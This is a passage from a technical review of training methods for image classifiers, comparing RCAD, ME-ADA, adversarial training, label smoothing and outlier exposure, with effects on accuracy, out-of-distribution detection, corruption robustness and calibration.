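As in FIG, rewarding entropy has the same goal as training toward a uniform target. Setlur and colleagues used α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 in most experiments, and α = 1 and λ = 0.1 on their smallest main dataset.

These weights make the entropy reward small. With 100 classes the entropy is at most log 100, or 4.6, so at λ = 0.02 it can lower the loss by no more than 0.09, which is about the loss on an image whose correct class gets a probability of 91%. ACET, by comparison, set λ to 1. RCAD also shares a weakness with FIG: the entropy term has the least effect where the classifier is most confident.

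Standard adversarial training with FGSM follows the gradient of the same loss as RCAD but takes a much smaller step, about 0.05 in these experiments, so the altered image still looks like the original. It also keeps the original label, which raises confidence in that class, whereas RCAD lowers it. CCAT lowers confidence on altered training images too, but only within a small ball around each original image, and it does so to reject attacks.

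The tenfold difference in step size doesn't translate exactly into a tenfold difference in distance. FGSM moves every pixel by the full step, whereas RCAD multiplies the step size by the gradient, so the distance also depends on how steep the loss is. In the one-feature model, the gradient at x = 1 is −0.24, and RCAD's step of 0.5 moves the point only to 0.88. At x = 3, where the model is 99.8% confident, the gradient is −0.005 and the point barely moves. The altered images shown in the paper look very different from the originals, so the steps must often be long, but the formula doesn't ensure this for images that the classifier already fits well.

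### ME-ADA, the main comparison method

RCAD's closest competitor in the experiments is maximum-entropy adversarial data augmentation (ME-ADA). Zhao, Liu and colleagues designed it in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020) to keep a classifier accurate under changed conditions when all its training data come from one source.

ME-ADA alternates between two phases. In one, it trains the classifier on the current training set. In the other, it changes each training image x₀ in several gradient steps that increase

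L(θ, x, y) + β · H(x) − γ · c(x, x₀),

where c is the squared distance between the two images in the network's internal representation. The first term favours images that the classifier gets wrong, the second favours images it is unsure about, and the third keeps the new image from drifting too far from the old one. ME-ADA then adds the new images to the training set with their original labels.

ME-ADA searches for images with high entropy, then trains the classifier to make confident predictions on them. RCAD uses only the loss to find images and trains the classifier to make high-entropy predictions on them. In the one-feature model, the first two ME-ADA terms both move the point at x = 1 left towards the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, the loss term still moves it left, but the entropy term moves it back towards the boundary.

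The theoretical case for ME-ADA's entropy term is shaky. It starts from the idea that a network generalises poorly to inputs when its internal representation keeps a lot of information about them. Nobody can calculate the amount of information for a deep network, but if each input leads to exactly one predicted class, it is at least as large as the entropy of the predicted classes across the whole dataset. ME-ADA estimates this entropy by averaging the softmax entropies of individual inputs. But that average measures how uncertain the prediction is once the input is known, which the derivation assumed to be zero. The term may still be useful, but the argument doesn't establish why.

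### Accuracy on unaltered test images

Setlur and colleagues compared the methods on four standard datasets and on two random subsets of CIFAR-100, containing 2,000 and 10,000 of its 50,000 training images. They trained a medium-sized network, ResNet-18, ten times for each result.

| Dataset | Ordinary | FGSM training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
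| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4% | 57.6% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100, all images | 76.4% | 73.2% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4% | 62.4% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 97.6% |

RCAD had the highest accuracy on all six datasets, while FGSM training lost accuracy on all of them. RCAD's gain over ordinary training ranged from 0.1 points on SVHN to 1.9 points on the smallest dataset. Most of these differences are larger than the variation between runs, since the 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.1 points or narrower. The comparison with ME-ADA is less even, because RCAD's settings were chosen for these datasets, while FGSM training and ME-ADA used settings from their original papers. A lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be due to that difference.

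The gain tends to shrink as the training set grows. RCAD raised accuracy from 11.9% to 14.8% with 500 CIFAR-100 images, and from 18.9% to 21.3% with 1,000. One would expect this from a method against overfitting, because chance patterns are more common in small samples.

Label smoothing, an older technique, is a stronger baseline for RCAD than adversarial training is. It doesn't change the images but softens their labels, for example by giving the correct class a probability of 80% and dividing the other 20% among the remaining classes. The next table compares RCAD and label smoothing on CIFAR-100, alone and together.

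| Training images | Label smoothing | RCAD | ME-ADA with label smoothing | RCAD with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29.2% | 30.4% | 30.5% | 32.2% |
| 10,000 | 61.5% | 61.9% | 61.15% | 63.1% |
| 50,000 | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 79.1% |

On the full dataset, label smoothing alone did about as well as RCAD alone (whose accuracy the paper gives as 77.3% in one place and 77.7% in another). But the two together beat label smoothing alone by 1.6 to 3.0 points, so RCAD has an effect that softening the labels on real images does not. When Setlur and colleagues added RCAD to four common forms of regularisation, including MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons.

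Larger networks mostly benefited less. With a much wider network, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 81.4% on the full CIFAR-100, and it rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with 10,000 training images. With 2,000 images the gain was as large as before, from 30.2% to 32.3%. Setlur and colleagues also fine-tuned a trained network on ImageNet with and without the entropy term. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.45% accuracy, and RCAD reached 77.76%. They call this result preliminary because they did not adjust RCAD's settings for ImageNet and could not fit ME-ADA into their graphics cards' memory.

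The paper also tests RCAD on regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. The networks output a mean and a variance, and the entropy term rewards a larger variance at the altered input. With RCAD, the networks gave the true values higher probability on four of five small datasets and lower probability on the fifth, on wine quality.

RCAD makes training up to 30% slower because every image needs a second pass through the network. ME-ADA needs about twice as much computation as RCAD because it takes repeated gradient steps.

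All these results come from the paper that introduced RCAD, and it is unclear whether anyone has replicated them. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses adversarial examples to lower a trained network's confidence on particular training examples that a user wants deleted. It describes RCAD as a regulariser, and its own method is not a successor to RCAD despite the similar name.

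### The long step and the uncertain label

RCAD differs from standard adversarial training in both step size and label, so the accuracy figures alone don't show which change helps. Setlur and colleagues varied the step size from 0.1 to 1.2 on 2,000 CIFAR-100 images. RCAD helped only when the step was larger than about 0.5. With smaller steps, the altered images were indistinguishable from the originals.

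One might expect small steps to do serious harm, because they ask the classifier to be both sure and unsure about nearly the same image. The loss resolves this conflict almost entirely in favour of the label. Suppose the step is so short that x̃ equals x. Setting the derivative of L − λH to zero shows that the best output gives the correct class a logit lead over every other class of

1 / (λ · p_y).

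At λ = 0.1, the correct class's logit leads the others by about 10, which gives it a probability of 99.6% among 100 classes. At λ = 0.02, the lead is 50, so the entropy term has practically no effect. A uniform target with the same weight as the real label would have lowered the correct class's probability to about 50%. With very small steps in RCAD, the entropy term therefore barely constrains a flexible network, which may be why such steps do not help.

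The choice of training label has a less clear effect than the size of the step. Setlur and colleagues also trained on the altered images with smoothed labels instead of the entropy reward. This did clearly worse than RCAD with a step of 0.02, but about as well with a step of 0.5, and possibly better on a few datasets. They find the similar performance unsurprising because they regard label smoothing as a relaxed form of the same idea.

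Label smoothing on the altered images improved accuracy about as much as RCAD did, which may challenge RCAD's rationale more than the paper suggests. Label smoothing still favours one class, and the value that worked best on most unaltered datasets leaves 80% of the probability there. The paper does not give a separate value for the altered images. If it was similar, the classifier learned to be fairly confident in the original class even after a long step, so low confidence would not be essential to the gain.

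The paper lacks two comparisons that would help to settle this. One would keep the full original label after the long step, and the other would reward entropy after an equally long step in a random direction. The second seems especially important, because random noise later turned out to account for most of AOE's improvement in detection.

### Attacked and corrupted images

RCAD's main experiments use unaltered images from the same source as the training data. Setlur and colleagues also tested the same networks against FGSM attacks, without adjusting any settings:

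| Training | CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.7% | 67.4% | 88.3% |
| FGSM training | 27.2% | 73.1% | 92.9% |
| ME-ADA | 27.6% | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| RCAD | 28.1% | 74.5% | 93.0% |

RCAD did about as well as ME-ADA and slightly better than FGSM training, partly because its accuracy was higher before the attack. The attack lowered RCAD's accuracy by between 2.3 and 2.8 points, and that of FGSM training by at most 0.2 points.

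The attack also seems to have been very weak. An undefended CIFAR-10 network was still 88.3% accurate under it, whereas FGSM had cut even Mądry's hardened network to 56.1% with changes of 8/255 per pixel. The paper gives the attack's strength as 0.05 in the L1 norm, the total of all changes, which is not comparable to changing every pixel by 0.05. The attack also takes only one gradient step, and RCAD has not been tested against even the 40-step search that had made CCAT look robust. Setlur and colleagues claim only that RCAD "may be somewhat robust".

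On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, RCAD and ME-ADA both consistently beat ordinary training. On some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise and glass blur, their accuracy was about 25 points higher. Neither was systematically better than the other, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer uncertain labels over original ones for handling corrupted images.

CCAT, by contrast, made the classifier much less accurate on noisy images, probably because it trains the classifier to give almost uniform outputs after changes too small to see. RCAD gives its entropy term little weight and applies it much farther from the original image. Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy under changed conditions. Training for lower confidence can therefore help or harm accuracy on corrupted images, depending on which training images it is applied to.

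### Why a long step removes noise features

Setlur and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain the gain in accuracy. Every example has a label y of +1 or −1, one true feature and d noise features. The true feature x₁ is normally distributed around βy, so its sign usually matches the label. The noise features are normally distributed around 0, independently of the label, but in a small training set some will correlate with it by chance.

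The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a score s, the weighted sum of all features. The sum of the squared weights can be at most 1. The best classifier has a weight of 1 on the true feature and 0 on all the others. Ordinary training on a finite sample gives the noise features some weight too.

The analysis makes RCAD easier to handle by replacing two functions. The margin loss, max(0, γ − y·s), takes the place of cross-entropy. It is zero once the score is on the correct side by at least γ. The entropy becomes exp(−|s|), which is also highest at the decision boundary and falls off at a similar rate far from it. The gradient of the margin loss on the input is then −y times the vector of weights w, and the altered example is

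x̃ = x − α·y·w.

Each feature moves in proportion to its own weight, and the score moves by exactly α towards the wrong class if the squared weights sum to 1. Examples beyond the margin have zero gradient, so they do not move.

A case with one noise feature shows why the step must be long. The true feature is exactly 2 or −2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the step is applied to every example. The last two columns give the average entropy reward, exp(−|s|), with a step of 2 and with no step.

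| Weight on true feature | Weight on noise | Accuracy | Reward, step of 2 | Reward, no step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 99.6% | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 93.3% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

A step of 2 roughly cancels the true feature's contribution to the score. The rest of the score comes mostly from the noise, which pushes it away from the boundary to either side, so training can raise the entropy by reducing the weight on the noise. Without a step, the true feature accounts for most of the score, and the easiest way to raise the entropy is to reduce the weight on that feature. The reward without a step is therefore highest for the least accurate classifier in the table.

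The theorem starts from a classifier with low training error. This classifier must already have learned the true feature to some extent, because otherwise the gradient would point in an uninformative direction. Under certain conditions, each further update on the entropy term increases the true feature's share of the weight and shrinks the noise weights by a constant factor. The combined size of the noise weights therefore falls below any chosen ε after a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε).

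In the proof, each update ends by rescaling the weights so that their squares sum to 1. Weight removed from the noise features therefore goes to the true feature. The networks in the image experiments are not rescaled this way. All of them except the ImageNet network apparently used the entropy term from the start of training.

### Two simulations

To illustrate the theorem, Setlur and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 examples, each with one true feature and eight noise features. The true feature was centred on 0.5 or −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise features had a standard deviation of 1. After 100 iterations of ordinary training, test accuracy was about 70%, which corresponds to roughly equal weight on the true feature and on all the noise features combined. Another 100 iterations with RCAD and a step of 0.7 raised accuracy to 100%. With a step of 0.01, RCAD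 made the classifier rely on the noise more than it had after ordinary training.

The agreement with the theory looks neat, but the simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | Values in the simulation |
|---|---|
| β at least of the order of the largest noise variance | 0.5 against 1 |
| Step α at most of the order of β | 0.7 against 0.5 |
| Step α at least of the order of the margin γ | 0.7 against 2 |
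| γ plus a multiple of the smallest variance at least β | 2 against 0.5, so it holds |
| Number of examples at least of the order of log(1/δ)/ε⁴ | 20 against about 30,000 |

In the last row, δ is the permitted probability of failure, here 5%, and the noise weights must fall below ε = 0.1. The full condition on the number of examples has another term that makes it stricter. "Of the order of" allows for constants that the theorem leaves open, so the first two conditions could hold if those constants are generous. The third is harder to satisfy this way, because the proof's formula for the entropy reward assumes that α is at least γ, with no constant in between. For the condition on the number of examples, no reasonable constant could make up the difference between 20 and 30,000.

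Setlur and colleagues' explanation of why a small step does harm does not quite fit this simulation either. They say that the true feature is still present after a small step, so the classifier has to unlearn it. In this simulation, however, the true feature is usually smaller than the noise, and a classifier that uses it gets a higher reward even with almost no step. After a step of 0.01, the reward averaged over all possible examples is 0.62 for a classifier that uses only the true feature and 0.52 for one that uses a single noise feature.

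The harm probably comes from the tiny training set. With only 20 examples and eight noise features, some weighted sum of the features will happen to stay close to 0, and putting weight on it raises the entropy on those examples. A step of 0.7 makes the incentive to do this much weaker by widening the gap between the two rewards to 0.82 against 0.46.

The other simulation is closer to a real network. Its two classes form interlocking half-moons in two dimensions, and another 623 dimensions contain only noise. Setlur and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on 20,000 examples. With ordinary training, the network classified all the training examples correctly but only 80.4% of new ones. RCAD reached 94.9%, ME-ADA 90.9% and FGSM training 78.8%. RCAD also led when the total number of dimensions rose to 1,000 (87.1%, against 74.3% for ordinary training) and when the noise was stronger (89.6%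 against 77.8%).

RCAD suppresses noise features well in this setting. But ME-ADA, which keeps the original labels, achieved most of the same improvement, much as label smoothing did on the images. Training on uncertain labels therefore seems to be a good way to make a network ignore such features, but not the only way.

### Confidence away from the training data

RCAD is based on the idea that a classifier should be less confident about inputs that look nothing like its training examples, and the paper calls its altered images out-of-distribution. However, the paper aims for higher accuracy, unlike earlier work that used adversarial examples for detection. It reports no AUROC, FPR95 or average confidence for inputs of unknown classes, so the experiments don't show whether an RCAD network is any less confident about a house number or an image of noise.

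The linear theory offers little reason to expect it. In the case with one noise feature, suppose that RCAD changes the weights from 0.8 and 0.6 to the ideal 1 and 0, and that the sigmoid function turns scores into probabilities. Take two inputs, each unusual in a single feature:

| Input | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| True feature 5, noise 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| True feature 0, noise 5 | 95.3% | 50% |

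The classifier becomes unsure about inputs that are extreme only in the noise feature, but more confident about inputs far out along the true feature, where an unknown class could easily be. Its score is still linear, so its confidence keeps rising with distance, as in Hein's theorem.

In the theory, the long step doesn't reach such distant inputs anyway. The conditions keep α from growing far beyond β, so most altered examples end up near the decision boundary along the true feature. They resemble the edge samples that Lee's generator was meant to produce, so Vernekar's objection that the gap between logits can still grow farther out applies here too.

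Accuracy depends only on the sign of the classifier's score, while confidence depends on its size. Doubling both original weights would leave every prediction unchanged but raise the confidence at the first input from 98.2% to 99.97%. The theorem fixes the overall size of the weights in advance and shows only how RCAD redistributes weight among the features.

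## 2020–2026: costs in accuracy, in detection and under changed conditions

Most of the results so far come from the groups that proposed each method. Other researchers have since compared training methods and measured their drawbacks. They mainly tested standard adversarial training, which uses gradient-generated examples with their original labels, and outlier exposure, which uses unaltered images with uniform targets. Their comparisons rarely include methods that combine gradient-generated examples with uncertain labels, such as RCAD and AOE.

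### Accuracy on unaltered images

Standard adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks by about eight points, and it can lower accuracy much more on ImageNet. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ImageNet networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. Fifteen were trained with standard PGD adversarial training, including a control that allowed no change to the images. The table shows the control and four networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. AUROC is averaged over 21 detectors and eight sets of outliers. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

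| Largest change per pixel in training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 0.889 | 3.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.873 | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.834 | 4.8% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.803 | 8.9% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.706 | 13.3% |

The usual explanation is that many features help classify ordinary images but are easy to attack. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this idea to Ilyas and colleagues and credits Tsipras and colleagues with showing that accuracy and robustness can conflict for some kinds of data.

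Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs by favouring features that an attack can't easily change. Suppose a hundred features each have a mean of 0.2 for class 1 and −0.2 for class 2, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each feature alone is a weak predictor, but the sign of their average gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.4 in the wrong direction reduces that to 2.3%. Suppose there is also a feature that is always 1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. The same attack can't change its sign, so adversarial training favours a classifier that uses only this feature. That classifier's accuracy is 90% with or without an attack, at least 7.7 points below the best achievable without one.

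If the attacker could move each feature by only 0.05, the hundred weak features would still give 93.3% accuracy, so there would be no reason to discard them. This fits the table, where the smallest changes reduce accuracy only slightly.

Another widely accepted cause of the accuracy loss, given in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), is that adversarial training tends to produce more complicated decision boundaries, which generalise less well to new images. More data should then help, and some methods do reduce the loss by adding unlabelled images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also cites theoretical work casting doubt on whether the loss is inherent. People recognise photographs accurately and hardly notice changes of 8/255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust to such changes should be possible in principle.

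All these explanations concern adversarial examples that keep their original labels. CCAT, which instead gives altered images nearly uniform labels, avoided most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10.

### Detection of unknown classes

In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested how adversarial training affects OOD detection. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD perturbations of up to 8/255, and combined each version with four detectors that depend on the classifier. Each set of outliers had 1,000 images. The table gives FPR95 on unaltered outliers.

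| Detector | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial | Internet photos, ordinary | Internet photos, adversarial | Uniform noise, ordinary | Uniform noise, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang's adjusted confidence | 24.7% | 72.8% | 30.3% | 70.9% | 12.1% | 100.0% |
| Dhamija's uncertainty training | 22.2% | 58.6% | 14.0% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1% | 68.6% | 24.6% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
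| Distance between internal features | 7.3% | 46.0% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training made detection much worse in most cases, even for the second and third detectors, which also train the network to be uncertain about outliers. The network trained with outlier exposure rejected all uniform noise, but accepted almost all of it when adversarial training was added.

Song and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' last convolutional layer. In the ordinary network, CIFAR-10 images formed groups clearly separate from the outliers, but in the adversarially trained network the two overlapped considerably. The features that adversarial training discards because they are too easy to attack may help set outliers apart.

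In return, adversarial training made attacks on outliers less successful. Liang's detector accepted every attacked ImageNet photograph with an ordinary network, but only 49.2% with an adversarially trained one. However, with the adversarially trained network it accepted 72.8% of unaltered photographs. An attacker who only wants to get past the detector could leave the image alone, so the true error under attack is at least 72.8%. The attack probably fell short of this because it also tried to make the classifier predict a chosen class. Its success at doing both fell from 100% to 20.0% with adversarial training.

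The experiment used one size of attack, which is large for this purpose. In Chen and colleagues' ALOE experiments, adversarial training with changes of 1/255 lowered the AUROC on unaltered images by only about four points. The ImageNet networks also lost more as the attack size increased, from less than two points at 0.5/255 to 18 points at 8/255.

Lower accuracy explains only part of the loss in detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence separates outliers from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677, because a network is often unsure when it is wrong. If these averages over all 56 networks held for each one, the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 54.6% would lower the AUROC by about 0.05. The average detector lost 0.18.

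### How the training recipe changes the best detector

Across all 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to that of the original ResNet-50 recipe (76.2%) and then declined slightly. The improvement comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks, which fill the range below 76%. The decline comes from recipes designed to raise accuracy. Only the PGD group was trained on adversarial examples, always with the original labels, and Krumpl and colleagues deliberately included no network trained for OOD detection. Their comparison therefore provides no direct evidence on uniform targets.

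MixUp, which softens labels by blending those of two images along with the images themselves, was among the training recipes that made familiar images and outliers overlap more. Making a classifier less confident between known classes evidently does not ensure that it will be less confident on images outside those classes.

The choice of detector also matters more for some training recipes than others. The kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone. Several leading detectors did best or nearly best on the original recipe, which their designers had probably used to develop them. GRAM, which compares statistics of features throughout the network, was one of the steadier detectors and lost only 1.7 points on average relative to that recipe. A new training method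 may therefore look good with one detector and much less so with another.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detection scores on networks trained with three methods, none of which uses adversarial examples. ConfidNet adds an output that estimates whether the classification is right. The DeVries method learns a confidence value by mixing the network's prediction with the true label during training. Deep Gamblers lets the network abstain for a fixed reward.

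On convolutional networks, scores based on the logits, such as energy, did best for outliers similar to the training images. Scores based on distances between internal features were more competitive for outliers less like the training images. This broad pattern held for all three recipes, but the best individual scores changed. The pattern disappeared with fine-tuned vision transformers, where scores based on how well a few main directions reconstruct the features did best. The best score for an ordinary network may not be the best after training on adversarial examples.

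### Outlier exposure and accuracy under changed conditions

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows the drawback of uniform targets most clearly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, three normally and three with outlier exposure, and averaged the results for each group. Outlier exposure used the TIN-597 photographs as outliers, with a weight of 0.5 on the outlier part of the loss. They tested the networks on known classes from two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption.

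Outlier exposure lowered accuracy under these conditions "by over 10%". It is unclear from the text whether this means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, and the underlying values appear only in a chart. The difference is fairly small in practice. If an ordinary network were 80% accurate, the first reading would leave 70% and the second 72%. Either would be a large loss for a method that had seemed to barely reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

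The averaging formula for uniform targets does not predict such a loss, since it leaves the most probable class unchanged. The loss presumably occurs because the network applies what it learned about outliers to other unfamiliar images. A blurred photograph of a dog lacks some features of a clean CIFAR-10 image, so the network may reduce its logits for that photograph too.

Suppose that a network chooses between two classes, that the correct class's logit is higher by 2 on average, and that a corruption adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 to this lead. The network then misclassifies 2.3% of the images. If outlier exposure reduces the average lead to 0.5 without changing the errors, it misclassifies 30.9%. If the lead and the errors shrank in proportion, no prediction would change. Training therefore reduces accuracy on corrupted images if it shrinks the lead by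 a larger factor than the errors.

Li and colleagues offer a similar but more general explanation, that the network has learned to be uncertain over a large set of inputs. Their comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include a network trained on the same outliers with a different label. They also report a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found a lower error rate when they trained with outliers from the start. The two groups used different outlier images, so the size of the loss may depend on which images are used.

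This result concerns uniform targets on real photographs, without gradient search. The evidence is mixed for examples made using gradients. RCAD improved accuracy on corrupted images, but CCAT made it much worse on noisy ones.

A trade-off between detection and accuracy under changed conditions can also arise without either technique. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments by Harun and colleagues on neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to map all images of a class to nearly the same internal features. Stronger collapse improved detection but hurt accuracy under changed conditions.

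### Ambiguous inputs, foreign inputs and the case for rejection

Li and colleagues object more broadly to using confidence as a detector, because confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A detector based on low confidence therefore flags ambiguous inputs from known classes along with inputs from outside them, and it misses outside inputs that strongly resemble one class.

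Such misses are common even in large networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on three sets of outliers. Detectors based on confidence, entropy, energy or the largest logit each accepted over 60% of the outliers on average. On the set closest to ImageNet, the confidence-based detector accepted 83% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56% with a very large transformer trained on internet-scale data.

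Uniform targets can reduce these misses, but foreign inputs still look like ambiguous familiar ones. GRAM is evidence that a detector can avoid this confusion. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, it separated outliers from familiar images with an AUROC of about 0.90, whether or not the network had classified the familiar images correctly. GRAM was no better than chance at telling correct classifications from wrong ones (0.50), while confidence distinguished them fairly well (0.85).

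Whether the confusion matters depends on what the system does with rejected inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say detection is meant to catch "silent failures", which are wrong predictions made with high confidence. By that standard, it can be right to reject an ambiguous photograph, a badly corrupted one and a foreign one if a person then looks at all three. Krumpl and colleagues also count sensor corruptions and unexpected environmental conditions among the inputs that a deployed system should detect. Neither paper presents this as a reply to Li, but together they offer a reasonable answer to part of the objection.

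Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model accepted 96% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, and they count these acceptances as errors. But SNLI has the same task and the same three answers, with sentences from image captions, so accepting an example is harmless if the model answers it correctly.

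However, the failure-based standard does not justify every rejection. CCAT rejected practically all noisy CIFAR-10 images, although an ordinary network classified most of them correctly. CCAT's training had caused most of the failures that its threshold caught. A fair test of such a method should therefore count against it any rejected input that an ordinary network classifies correctly.

### Confidence on ordinary inputs

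A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that they are most overconfident on images that are easy to attack, although the pattern was less consistent on ImageNet.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers. But on unaltered images they were not always better calibrated, and their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some had trained on extra data that the ordinary networks did not get,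 so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

The average calibration errors reported for CIFAR-10, 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones, can't be on the usual scale. On that scale, an overconfident network that is right 95% of the time can have a calibration error of at most 0.05.

Less overconfidence can turn into underconfidence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derived this for two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability of class 1 at some input, and let an attack be able to shift the network's probability by β in either direction. Adversarial training then minimises

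−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β),

where α is the probability of class 1 before the attack. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network outputs 0.74 instead of 0.9. The correct class still has the highest probability, but that probability is lower than it should be, even though every training example kept its full original label. The derivation treats β as fixed, but β depends on the network that training produces, so the derivation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

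The ImageNet series of Krumpl and colleagues fits this prediction. Calibration error fell from 3.5% to 1.2% and then rose to 13.3% as the changes used in training grew. The network may have gone from mildly overconfident to nearly calibrated and then increasingly underconfident, although their measure does not record the direction of the error. A small amount of adversarial training may thus improve calibration, while the amount researchers commonly use for robustness may make the network underconfident.

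Lower confidence is more useful when accuracy is also lower. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training substantially improved calibration on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. But *Soften to Defend* (2024) found that calibration on attacked images worsened rapidly as adversarial training continued, even though it had improved on unaltered images. A network can therefore be underconfident on unaltered images and still give misleading confidence under attack.

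All these calibration results concern examples that were made using gradients and kept their original labels. Training on outliers with uniform targets does not necessarily make a network underconfident on ordinary images, if the outliers are far enough from those images. After ACET, which lowers confidence around noise, Hein's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.8% and an accuracy of 91.6%, so it was still overconfident by about three percentage points. Outliers closer to real photographs are more likely to reduce confidence on those photographs, because their uniform targets compete with the ordinary labels.
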